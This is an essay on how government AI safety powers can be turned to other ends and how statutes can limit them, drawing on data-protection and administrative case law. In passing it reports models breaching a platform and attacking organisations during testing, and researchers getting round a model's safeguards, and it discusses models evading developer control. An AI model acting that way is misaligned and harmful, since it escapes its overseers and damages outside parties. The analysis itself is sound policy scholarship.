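# Purpose limits, use restrictions and narrow drafting for AI safety powers

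## AI safety powers and the ways they can be turned to other ends

An AI safety power is a government's legal authority over AI developers or their models, intended to reduce risks from AI. An official with this power might demand a developer's internal documents, test a model or halt its release. Most of these powers are recent, and most apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though each law defines them differently. Legislators are mainly concerned with large dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

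Events in 2026 made loss of control less hypothetical. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People who want strong safety powers can point to such incidents and to the patchy record of voluntary disclosure. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that not all developers were voluntarily reporting enough to protect the public.

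The opposing worry is about the government. An official who can halt a product or read a company's confidential files has leverage over that company, and can use it just as effectively for ends unrelated to safety. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the US government's power to sanction AI companies "faces few clear limits" and so puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Repurposing means using a power, or information gained through it, for an end other than the one for which the legislature granted the power.

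### What governments can do in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains three of the main kinds of power. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

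The mildest power is the information demand in *Article 91* of the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act. The Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it must keep under the Act, and for any additional information needed to assess its compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

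Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office may do this to check compliance when the documents have proved insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

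Market restrictions are the most severe of the three. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply with a request. Oddly, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, while withdrawal and recall are subject only to the condition that covers the whole list, "where necessary and appropriate".

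So far the Commission has moved cautiously. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches, and Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Some observers fear too little enforcement rather than too much. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

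American states have mostly chosen the lighter power of requiring reports. In California, a developer of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months by default.

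New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) follows California's law closely but is stricter in places. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must cover ownership, addresses, contact persons and anything else the office decides to require.

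The federal government has no comparable statute. It does have Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order provides for voluntary pre-release review, in which developers may give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A voluntary scheme is a power only in a loose sense, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already describes this one as a "de facto" licensing system. The White House had still not published the scheme's detailed framework in mid-October.

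### Four ways of repurposing

An official can turn powers like these to other ends in at least four ways. The short examples that follow are invented.

The most straightforward way to use a safety power for another purpose is to stretch its trigger, meaning the facts that must exist, or the finding an official must make, before the power can be used. Suppose a regulator may suspend any model that poses "a serious risk to public safety". Weeks before an election, a popular chatbot starts giving blunt answers about the government's handling of a flood. The right official makes a finding, in the required form, that distrust of official flood warnings endangers the public, and the regulator suspends the chatbot.

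Lawyers can honestly disagree about what counts as stretching a power, and the EU's inquiry is already an example. The AI Act exempts research, and the summer's breaches happened during tests. Euronews, in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment at all. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A court can settle this dispute because the Act's text is public, but it has no such opening when the trigger for a power is secret. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold for review and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this concentration of authority because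 no outsider is placed to catch errors.

Reusing information gathered under a safety power is harder to notice than reusing the power itself. For example, a safety inspector might copy a month of chat logs to check whether a model's safeguards held up, and the police might then ask for those logs to find out who used the model to organise a strike. The inspection would be proper and the agency would have used its power only once, but if the inspector handed over the logs, the strikers would be in a police file, and probably none of them would learn how they got there.

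Both state laws allow reports to be shared within government. California's Attorney General or its Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security when doing so. New York's office may send other government bodies the confidential risk summaries as well as the incident reports, and it may consider the same risks but need not. Some of this sharing is justified, because an office that learns of an attempted cyberattack ought to be able to tell the people who can stop it. But neither statute has a rule on what the receiving agency may do with the information.

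Officials can also misuse a safety power by hinting at how they might use it. Suppose a developer is waiting for the result of a safety evaluation. A deputy minister telephones the chief executive and says that evaluations go faster when relations are good, and that the company's lawsuit over a government contract has not helped relations. The company drops the lawsuit, and the evaluation ends the following week. A court has no order to annul, and the only evidence is one person's memory of the call. Officials can be less explicit when the possible penalty is large, as 3% of worldwide turnover is.

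Threats are hard to police partly because lawful regulation also involves bargaining. Under Article 93, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission requests any measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Unlike the deputy minister's telephone call, this process requires the commitments to address a systemic risk and ends in a formal decision.

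The last way is to use a substitute power, a different and usually broader authority that lets the government reach the same result without the safety power's limits. For example, a statute might let a safety agency halt a model for fourteen days if it finds in writing that the model helps people make biological weapons. The agency's scientists decline to make that finding. The trade ministry then bans the model's export under an old customs law that requires no finding. Because the company cannot tell its foreign users from its domestic ones, it switches the model off for everybody, even though nobody has breached the safety statute.

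Something close to this has happened, although there was no safety statute to bypass. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's most capable models. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the order "tantamount to a blanket ban". He listed three explanations in circulation: Anthropic had shared a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, the order escalated an earlier quarrel over the Pentagon's use of Claude, or outside researchers had got round the model's safeguards and put it to dangerous use. The order looks like a safety measure with an awkward legal basis if the last explanation is true, and like retaliation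 if the quarrel was the reason. Froman doubted that anyone would ever know which explanation was right.

He himself concluded that without legislation the government can regulate AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions", by which he meant export controls and the designation of companies as supply-chain risks. This gives some support to the case for safety powers, because a government denied a narrow power still has the broad ones already on the books, and officials who believe they face an emergency will use them. Opponents can fairly reply that a new statute just adds another power unless it also closes off the old ones.

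### The tools against it

Legislators have already developed drafting tools for this problem in data protection, tax and census secrecy, and the oversight of intelligence agencies. The most general is purpose limitation, which allows officials to use information or a power only for the purpose stated when they collected or received it, or for a compatible one. This rule directly targets misuse, but breaches are hard to prove because somebody has to show the official's real purpose. The June export order suggests how hard that can be even when the whole industry is watching.

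Other tools avoid the question of motive. A closed trigger lists every circumstance that allows the power to be used, without a catch-all such as "or otherwise". The regulator in the flood example would then have to find a listed danger, such as a biological or cyber threat, and could not. A ban on data reuse forbids named uses of information whatever the reason for them. If the inspector's statute had kept chat logs from the police, the strikers would not have needed to prove anyone's intentions. Legislators can also exclude content-based criteria, which are tests for using a power that depend on the content of a model's output or the viewpoint it expresses. This would also block the regulator in the flood example, whose whole complaint was about what the chatbot told people.

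None of these limits restricts the substitute power, because limits written into one statute do not normally apply to another. To restrict it, a legislature needs an exclusivity clause, which makes one statute the only lawful route to a given kind of action. Such a clause would have barred the trade ministry in the example from using customs law to do what the safety agency's scientists would not support.

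Somebody also has to notice a breach and be able to act on it. Public reporting can help people notice breaches. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, in anonymous and aggregated form, on safety incidents at the companies. The Office need not record which agencies received the incident reports or what they did with them, though enforcing a rule against repurposing would require that record. Acting on a breach depends on standing, the legal right to bring a case, which in US federal courts requires a concrete injury to the person suing. A company under a suspension order has an obvious injury. The strikers may have one too, but they can't sue until they find out about it.

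All these tools differ from a sunset clause, under which a power lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A sunset clause limits how long a power lasts, not what it can be used for, so an official can misuse a two-year power on its first day.

Limits on AI safety powers are easy to draft if officials are willing to respect them. But the government that a limit is meant to restrain also writes the findings, decides what to classify, chooses which statutes to use and often has the votes to amend them. If statutory wording cannot restrain a government with those advantages, opponents have a strong case for granting no AI safety powers, and supporters would have to look for safeguards elsewhere. The test for each drafting tool is therefore whether it still binds a government that wants to escape it.

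## What it means to bind a power to its purpose

Purpose limitation is most developed in data protection law, where regulators and courts have spent decades deciding when an organisation that collected information for one purpose may use it for another. Their answers are more precise than most of what courts have said about the purposes of official powers in general.

### Specified purposes and compatible uses

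The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed most handling of personal data in the European Union since 2018. Article 5(1)(b) requires an organisation to have "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" when it collects personal data, and forbids it from later processing the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities, explained both duties in Opinion 03/2013. Hunton's *Purpose limitation clarity at last* ranked the Opinion among the group's most important work. The Opinion interpreted the law that preceded the GDPR, but the wording of the rule has barely changed since. The Working Party's *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013) defended the rule as a way of honouring the expectations people usually have about what will happen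 to the data they hand over.

A stated purpose has to rule something out. The Working Party thought "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. By that standard, "AI safety" is too vague as well. A purpose can also be too specific, and Mondaq's *Neither too general so as to be meaningless* warns in its full title against purposes that become "overly rigid".

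The duty to avoid incompatible uses is looser than it sounds. The new use need not match the old purpose; it must only not be incompatible with it, and the Working Party took this double negative as a deliberate grant of flexibility. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what an organisation must consider when it wants to use data for something new:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
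- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation;
- the nature of the data, with more care for sensitive kinds such as health data or criminal records;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption, or replacing names with codes.

The list is open-ended and no factor has a fixed weight. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* treats the factors as examples and suggests that meeting even one may be enough.

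The opening words of Article 6(4) matter more to governments than the rest of it. They let an organisation skip the compatibility test if the person consents, or if a law authorises the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to pursue one of the aims in Article 23. Those aims include national security, public security, the prosecution of crime and taxation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has applied these rules to a company and to a public prosecutor. The company was Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. According to Data Protection Insider's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation*, after a technical problem in April 2018, Digi copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for testing. In September 2019 an ethical hacker broke into the copy and told the company. Digi reported the breach to the Hungarian data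 protection authority, which fined it.

In *Case C-77/21* (2022), the CJEU held that purpose limitation did not forbid such a test database if the testing was compatible with the original purpose of performing customers' contracts. It looked for a close and logical link between the two and saw one, since errors in a customer database can disrupt the service that customers pay for, but it left the final decision to the Hungarian court. But Digi had kept the copy for some seventeen months, and the CJEU held that storage limitation, the rule against keeping data for longer than the purpose requires, bars a company from keeping a test database once it has finished testing and correcting errors.

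5 Essex Chambers' *An Inspektor Calls on the CJEU* (2023) recounts how, after an incident in a Bulgarian bar, the authorities first treated a man known as VS as a victim and later also charged him. He then sued the prosecutor's office for damages, and the office wanted to use its criminal files to defend itself. In *Inspektor v Inspektorata kam Visshia sadeben savet* (2022), the CJEU held that investigating a crime and prosecuting someone for it are different purposes, even for the same authority in the same case. However, the EU directive on police data allows an authority to use data collected for one of these purposes for the other if a law authorises it and the processing is necessary and proportionate. Defending a damages claim fell under the GDPR instead, and the CJEU accepted that it could count as a task in the public interest.

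In *Inspektor*, the CJEU distinguished finely between purposes but let the state move from one to another with a suitable legal authorisation. This constrains an official acting alone, but it constrains a government much less if the government can get a new authorisation through parliament.

### Could the state have collected the data afresh?

In German constitutional law, purpose rules bind parliament too. The Federal Constitutional Court derives them from rights in the German constitution, including a right to "informational self-determination" (control over one's own data), and it can strike down a statute that breaks them. The *Judgment of the First Senate of 14 July 1999* (1999), on phone surveillance by the foreign intelligence service, required the service to use what it learned only for the purpose that had justified the collection.

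For years the Court asked, much as the GDPR does, whether a new use was "incompatible" with the original purpose. It explained a stricter test in the *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016* (2016), on the counter-terrorism powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). A judge applies that test in steps.

The judge first asks whether the purpose has changed. It hasn't if the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, such as people's lives. The BKA may then treat the data as a lead in a new terrorism investigation without proving a fresh danger.

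Any other use is a change of purpose and needs its own statutory basis. Under the test of hypothetical re-collection, the judge then considers whether, if the state did not already have the data, the constitution would allow it to collect them for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means. The new purpose must be about as weighty as the one that justified the original surveillance, and the data must provide a specific basis for further investigation in the individual case. For the most intrusive methods, bugging a home and hacking a computer, the state must show the same degree of danger for each new use as it did for the original collection.

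The Court said that it did not apply the test "rigidly", and that an authority may sometimes receive data that it has no power to collect itself. Both the sender and the recipient need a legal basis, which the Court compared to a double door. Judge Michael Eichberger partly dissented because he thought the majority demanded too much of the legislature. The majority kept the requirement of comparable weight because purpose limitation would otherwise mean practically nothing in public security.

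The *Order of the First Senate of 10 November 2020* (2020) extended the test to data sharing between the police and the intelligence services. The *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) exposed a gap in it. Police in Hesse were using a platform from the American company Palantir to search across databases in about 14,000 cases a year. The Federal Constitutional Court observed that purpose limitation dates from a time when people read and linked files by hand. Software can combine lawfully held records into a profile that no officer could have assembled. The Court concluded that purpose limitation alone might then be inadequate, and that the legislature must also restrict the types of data, the methods of analysis or the dangers that justify using them. An AI safety agency that ran its own analysis software over years of incident reports would raise the same problem.

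The 2023 judgment also requires authorities to label data, because an officer who doesn't know why a colleague collected a record can't tell whether a new use is allowed. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-rights organisation involved in the complaints, objected that the police did not mark the origin of their data at all. The Court could not rule on this because the complainants had not argued it properly.

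Germany's Parliament rewrote the BKA's statute in 2017 specifically to implement the 2016 judgment, as the *Judgment of 1 October 2024* (2024) records, but the Court found parts of the new version unconstitutional. It allowed the BKA to store basic data about people in a shared police network, in case the data proved useful later, merely because those people had been charged with an offence. The Court's press release, *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024), explains that storing data as a precaution is itself a change of purpose. The statute therefore needed a threshold for storage and a time limit. In practice, the BKA did consider whether someone was likely to be linked to future crimes, but the Court judged the power by the text of the law, which did not require this.

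Critics doubt that such victories change much. The day after the 2016 ruling, Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2016, *Bundesverfassungsgericht kippt BKA-Gesetz*) asked whether it was a Pyrrhic victory for civil liberties, another "yes, but" decision. Bäuerle (2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*) counts nearly three dozen earlier rulings on the security authorities' information powers in which the Court asked for improvements rather than rejecting the tool outright. He writes that federal and state legislatures started a wave of new laws on police data analysis after the 2023 judgment, and that two of these already face constitutional complaints. Botta (2026, *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*) argues that the laws are unconstitutional even before any search begins, because they let the police permanently pool data on victims, witnesses and bystanders. In September 2026 the federal government was seeking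 further powers for the police and the migration office, and experts told parliament that the bills went too far (Köver 2026, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*).

So governments have tried again despite the German test, but it has forced them to do so in public, with a new statute that the same Court can examine. Strict separation also has drawbacks, and the defenders of the Hesse platform had a serious case. In its explanatory memorandum, the state government argued that separate databases, each with its own purpose limits, had hidden signs of danger. It cited failures to share information during a nationwide series of murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group.

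### Test results at the tax office

A hypothetical case shows how the two tests differ. A safety agency has obtained a developer's evaluation of a new model. The file contains test scores, transcripts of testers trying to get the model's help with a nerve agent, and logs of who ran each test and for how long. The tax authority asks for the logs because it suspects that the developer has avoided payroll tax by calling its testers contractors. The immigration authority wants the logs so it can check whether foreign testers worked more hours than their visas allow.

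The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people, so it does not protect most of the file. It applies to the testers' names and hours, but not to the model's scores and weaknesses unless they reveal something about a person. The German test also grew out of individual rights, mainly in cases of covert surveillance. A legislature that wants either test to protect a company's safety evaluations has to write it into the AI statute.

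Unless a law authorises the transfer, the safety agency should refuse both requests, because the compatibility factors weigh against them. Preventing a chemical attack has almost no link with collecting payroll tax or enforcing visa rules. The agency has the testers' names only because their employer had to hand over the file. The transfer could lead to a tax bill or, for a foreign tester, deportation. Replacing the names with codes would not help, because both authorities want to identify people.

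Such a law could change the answer. Article 23 lists taxation, so parliament could authorise the transfer in a short clause of a tax act. Immigration control is not listed, but a government could present it as a matter of public security or another important public interest. A court would still have to find the law necessary and proportionate, but it would no longer consider whether payroll tax is related to nerve agents.

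Under the re-collection test, the result depends on how the agency got the logs. If it sent the developer an ordinary demand for documents, a law allowing the transfer might well pass the test, because tax inspectors can often demand an employer's payroll records in much the same way. The logs would still have to give the inspectors a specific lead. The same applies to immigration officers with a similar power over employers. But if the agency had secretly monitored the testers' messages because it feared that one of them was stealing the nerve-agent transcripts, it could not share those messages, even if parliament voted to allow it. No court applying the German test should allow comparable surveillance to check payroll tax or working hours.

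The compatibility test measures how closely two purposes are related, while the re-collection test measures whether the new purpose is important enough. Under the German re-collection test, a murder investigation could justify access to even the secretly monitored messages, although it has nothing to do with model safety. For an AI statute, the re-collection test protects better against a parliament that keeps adding new uses. But it gives little protection to information that officials collected by mild means, and most AI reporting duties are mild.

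### Using a power for the wrong end

An official can repurpose a power without reusing any information, for example by suspending a model to punish its maker. Courts deal with this under the doctrine of improper purpose, which lets them annul an act if the official had the formal power to do it but did it for a purpose the law did not intend.

The leading English case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England complained about the price they got under a national milk scheme. A statute let the minister refer such complaints to a committee of investigation and put no express limit on his choice. He refused, and a letter from one of his officials suggested that he wanted to avoid pressure to act if the committee agreed with the farmers. The House of Lords held that Parliament had granted the discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act, and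 that the courts decide what those are by reading the Act as a whole. A minister could not use his discretion to frustrate them. The minister had to reconsider, and the committee eventually supported the farmers, but he declined to follow its advice.

*Congreve v Home Office* (1976) is closer to the kind of leverage that worries AI companies. The British government had announced that the annual fee for a colour television licence would rise from £12 to £18. Thousands of people renewed early at the old price, which was lawful, and the Home Office threatened to revoke their licences unless they paid the extra £6. The statute placed no conditions on the power to revoke, but the Court of Appeal held that the Home Office could not use it to extract money that Parliament had not authorised it to demand. Congreve could show the court a written threat, which a developer who had received only hints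 by telephone would not have.

The equivalent in EU law is "misuse of powers", one of the grounds on which the EU courts can annul an act under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The CJEU defines it as using a power solely or mainly to achieve an end other than the stated one, or to evade a procedure that the Treaties prescribe. Applicants need "objective, relevant and consistent" evidence, and few succeed. A developer could still raise this ground against a Commission decision under the AI Act. The Act makes this slightly easier by requiring every information request to state a purpose, which the developer can compare with what the Commission later does.

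Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to restrict Convention rights for any purpose other than those the Convention allows. In *Merabishvili v Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the Georgian authorities had arrested a former prime minister on reasonable suspicion of a crime. But months later, officials took him from his cell at night so that the chief prosecutor could question him about the death of an earlier prime minister and the former president's finances. By nine votes to eight, the judges found that obtaining this information had become the main purpose of his detention. An authority can therefore act lawfully at first and breach Article 18 later, which matters for any safety power that officials use over months, such as a continuing suspension.

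American courts focus on whether an agency has told the truth about its reasons. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his department had looked for another agency to request it. The Supreme Court agreed that Ross had the legal power to add the question and that the evidence could support his choice. But it sent the decision back by five votes to four, because the stated reason was "contrived".

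The rule against pretext, together with the deadline for printing the census forms, then led a determined government to abandon the question. Two weeks after the ruling, President Trump ordered agencies to compile citizenship data from existing government records instead. The majority also limited its holding by saying that a court may not set aside a policy just because politics influenced it. A safety agency that gave a true but unattractive reason would be harder to challenge on this ground than one that made up a respectable reason.

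### Purposes that exclude nothing

All these doctrines work only if the purpose is narrow enough to violate. If a statute lets a minister act "in the interests of public safety, national security and the economy", a judge who follows *Padfield* and reads the statute as a whole will find few ends outside it. The AI Act is open to this criticism. Its first article lists the internal market, trustworthy AI, health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law, the environment and innovation among its aims, and few public goals that a Commission official might pursue would fall outside that list.

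In the 2016 BKA case, the Federal Constitutional Court considered a statute with such a clause. It let the BKA reuse counter-terrorism data to protect witnesses and other people, but defined that purpose only by a general reference to the BKA's tasks. The Court held the clause unconstitutional for that reason alone. German law does not treat "the agency's tasks" as a purpose, because that would permit whatever the agency does. The English and American doctrines have no comparable rule against a vague purpose, and judges there generally have to accept the statute's aims as written.

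Supporters of strong safety powers have a reason to want broad wording. Legislators do not know what the next dangerous capability will be, and a purpose limited to biological weapons would not let an agency use the power against a model that attacks power grids. A legislature can reduce much of this risk by stating the purpose twice. The statute can set a fairly general aim, such as preventing deaths and serious damage from a model's capabilities, and then require the official to name the particular danger in each order. A court can compare the order with that danger even if the general aim would cover almost anything. The BKA judgments similarly start from the specific investigation and the specific interests that justified it.

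### When an official has two reasons

Officials seldom act for one reason. Even when a power's purpose is clear, the official using it may have both a safety concern and a grudge. Suppose an agency's scientists report that a model gives partial help with a dangerous pathogen, and the minister suspends the model for fourteen days. The developer has recently sued the government over a contract, and an adviser writes in an email that the suspension "will also teach them to sue us".

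A court that annuls an act only if the improper purpose was the *sole* one will uphold the suspension, because the pathogen report is genuine. This test is the weakest control, since a competent official can nearly always find one honest safety reason. Similar wording in the statute would have the opposite effect. If the law said that the minister could suspend models "solely" to prevent serious harm, the email might be enough to invalidate the order. Drafters should therefore say whether safety must be the only reason for a suspension, or whether it is enough that retaliation was not the only reason.

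Under a *predominant* purpose test, the judge has to decide which reason weighed more. The CJEU's "exclusive or main purpose" test and the test in *Merabishvili* both work this way. The House of Lords used a version of it in *R v Southwark Crown Court, ex parte Bowles* (1998), which concerned a power to demand documents in order to trace the proceeds of crime. It held that the police could have the documents if tracing proceeds was their dominant purpose, even if they also picked up evidence of an offence, but not if they mainly wanted to build a prosecution. In the pathogen case, a judge would probably want to know whether the scientists or the adviser first proposed the suspension. The choice of words can matter a great deal, as when Congress loosened US surveillance law in 2001 by changing "the purpose" to "a significant purpose".

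A *but-for* test avoids ranking motives. The judge asks whether the minister would have suspended the model if the developer had never sued. If the agency had found similar weaknesses in five other models and each time sent a warning letter with a month to fix the problem, the suspension looks like retaliation for the lawsuit, and the court should strike it down. If the agency had suspended all five, the order stands, even if the minister also wanted to retaliate.

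The predominant and but-for tests can give opposite answers. Suppose safety was the minister's main reason for the order, but without the lawsuit the minister would only have sent a warning letter. The order passes the predominant test and fails the but-for test. The results are reversed if the minister acted mainly out of spite but would have had to suspend such a dangerous model anyway. The but-for test seems better for a safety statute because it leaves a necessary suspension in place whatever the minister's motive. It can also be decided on evidence of how the agency treated other companies, which is easier to prove than a state of mind. The test is harder to apply to the first model with a new kind of danger, because there are no similar cases to compare it with.

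The choice of test matters less if the company can't get evidence. In England the claimant normally has to prove the improper purpose, although the judges in *Padfield* said that a court may infer that a minister had no good reason if he gives none and the facts point against him. EU law also puts the burden on the applicant. The Strasbourg court assigns no fixed burden under Article 18 and considers all the material, including circumstantial evidence, but it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. American courts presume that officials act properly, and usually consider only the agency's own record unless the challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith.

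US constitutional law is more helpful to people who claim retaliation for protected speech. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v Doyle* (1977), a teacher lost his job after telephoning a radio station about a school memo, and after several unrelated incidents. The Supreme Court required him to show that his protected speech had been a substantial factor in the decision. If he did, the school board had to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. This put the burden on the party that had the files and knew how the decision was made.

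The June 2026 export order against Anthropic suggests how much that shift could matter. If the real reason for the order never comes out, as Froman expected, a company that must prove the government's main purpose will lose. If a statute instead required the company to show only that an earlier quarrel had played a substantial part, the government would then have to produce evidence that it would have issued the same order against a rival with the same model and no quarrel. Officials could still prepare a file with that test in mind, and they would have good reason to if they expected a lawsuit.

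## Enumerated triggers and closed definitions

An official's motives are hard to prove, but a court can often check whether the facts a statute requires existed when the official acted. If a minister may halt a model only after tests show that it helps people make nerve gas, a developer whose model gives no such help can win its case without proving why the minister acted.

How much a trigger excludes depends on its wording. A closed definition usually begins with "means" and then lists everything it covers. "Includes", "such as" and "or otherwise" leave the list open, so an official can argue that something unlisted is also covered.

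### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger for an AI safety power settles seven matters, and a drafter who leaves one out hands it to the official.

A trigger can specify who or what must pose the risk. If the danger must come from a frontier model, an official can't use the power against a cloud company, or against a developer for something unrelated to what its model does. Wording like "a model or its developer" lets the official act because of the developer's owners, politics or other business.

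The trigger also has to specify which kinds of harm count. A trigger limited to death, injury and property damage excludes lost votes, lost trust and embarrassment. One based on "public safety" might include them, and one based on "the public interest" certainly would.

A severity threshold excludes smaller harms, even those of a listed kind. *California SB 53* (2025) counts a risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. A chatbot that worsened the depression of thousands of users, one at a time, would not meet this threshold.

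A trigger can set the required likelihood of harm too low or too high. "May cause" excludes almost nothing, because almost anything may happen, while "is likely to cause" excludes too much if it means more likely than not. For example, a model that raised the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from one in a thousand to one in a hundred would be extremely dangerous, but an epidemic would still be unlikely. Drafters can avoid both problems by requiring that the model materially increase the risk above what it would be if people did not have the model.

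A rule on evidence stops an agency from acting on rumours, press reports or complaints from rivals. The statute might require a written finding based on tests that the agency describes. The AI Act's requirement of a "serious and substantiated concern" is such a rule.

If a minister alone decides whether the facts required by a trigger exist, and courts defer to the minister, the other parts of the trigger do little to constrain the minister. A statute can instead assign that finding to a technical panel that the minister can't overrule, so anyone who wants a pretext for using the power has to get scientists to support it. The statute should also specify whether judges review if the finding was correct, or only if a reasonable panel could have made it.

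Finally, the law can require the official to try milder measures first. This prevents a halt when a filter or a delay would be enough. It also makes the power less useful for punishment, since the developer can avoid a halt by fixing the problem.

These limits work only if the official must satisfy every part of the trigger. A trigger that covers threats to "national security, foreign policy, or the economy" is at least as broad as the broadest of the three, because the official can choose which one to invoke.

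### Two definitions of AI risk

California defines "catastrophic risk", and Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines "systemic risk". Both definitions use the word "means", so both are formally closed, but they differ in almost every clause.

| | California, "catastrophic risk" | EU, "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model | "High-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models |
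| Kind of harm | Death, serious injury, damage to or loss of property | Negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole" |
| Severity | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | A "significant impact" on the EU market, with no figure |
| Likelihood | A "foreseeable and material" risk | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects |
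| How the harm happens | One of three listed pathways | Any way that can spread "at scale across the value chain" |
| Exclusions | Three | None |

The three pathways do most to narrow California's definition, because the model must follow at least one of them. In the first, it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In the third, it evades the control of its developer or user. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarizes these as weapons uplift, "autonomous crime" and loss of control. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus on catastrophic risk with more immediate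 concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy, none of which meets the definition by itself.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that a model provides if it is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model that recites a chemistry textbook therefore poses no catastrophic risk under this definition by doing so. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

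The numbers were a political choice, as nothing in the science of AI favours 50 people over 100. The threshold in an earlier version of the bill was more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis gives the figure of 50 that became law. A judge can apply either number. The drawback is that the threshold can exclude conduct similar to what the law describes. When models under test attacked outside companies in 2026, their conduct resembled California's cyberattack pathway, but it would count as a catastrophic risk only if it pointed to mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

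The EU definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a harm that an ordinary chatbot causes just as easily shouldn't qualify. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, so at least this part of the definition has a numerical threshold.

But the list of harms ends with "the society as a whole", and it is hard to think of a public concern that this phrase excludes. The list looks closed, but the phrase leaves it almost as open as "or otherwise" would. On a literal reading, a model can even pose a systemic risk because of its "reach" in the market, since the Act joins reach to the list of negative effects with "or".

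There is a good argument for the EU's breadth. A model that let someone manipulate an election across several countries might injure nobody and damage no property, so California's definition would not cover it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, singles out four risks for close attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. That list gives developers a better idea of what to expect, but signing is voluntary and the code does not amend the Act.

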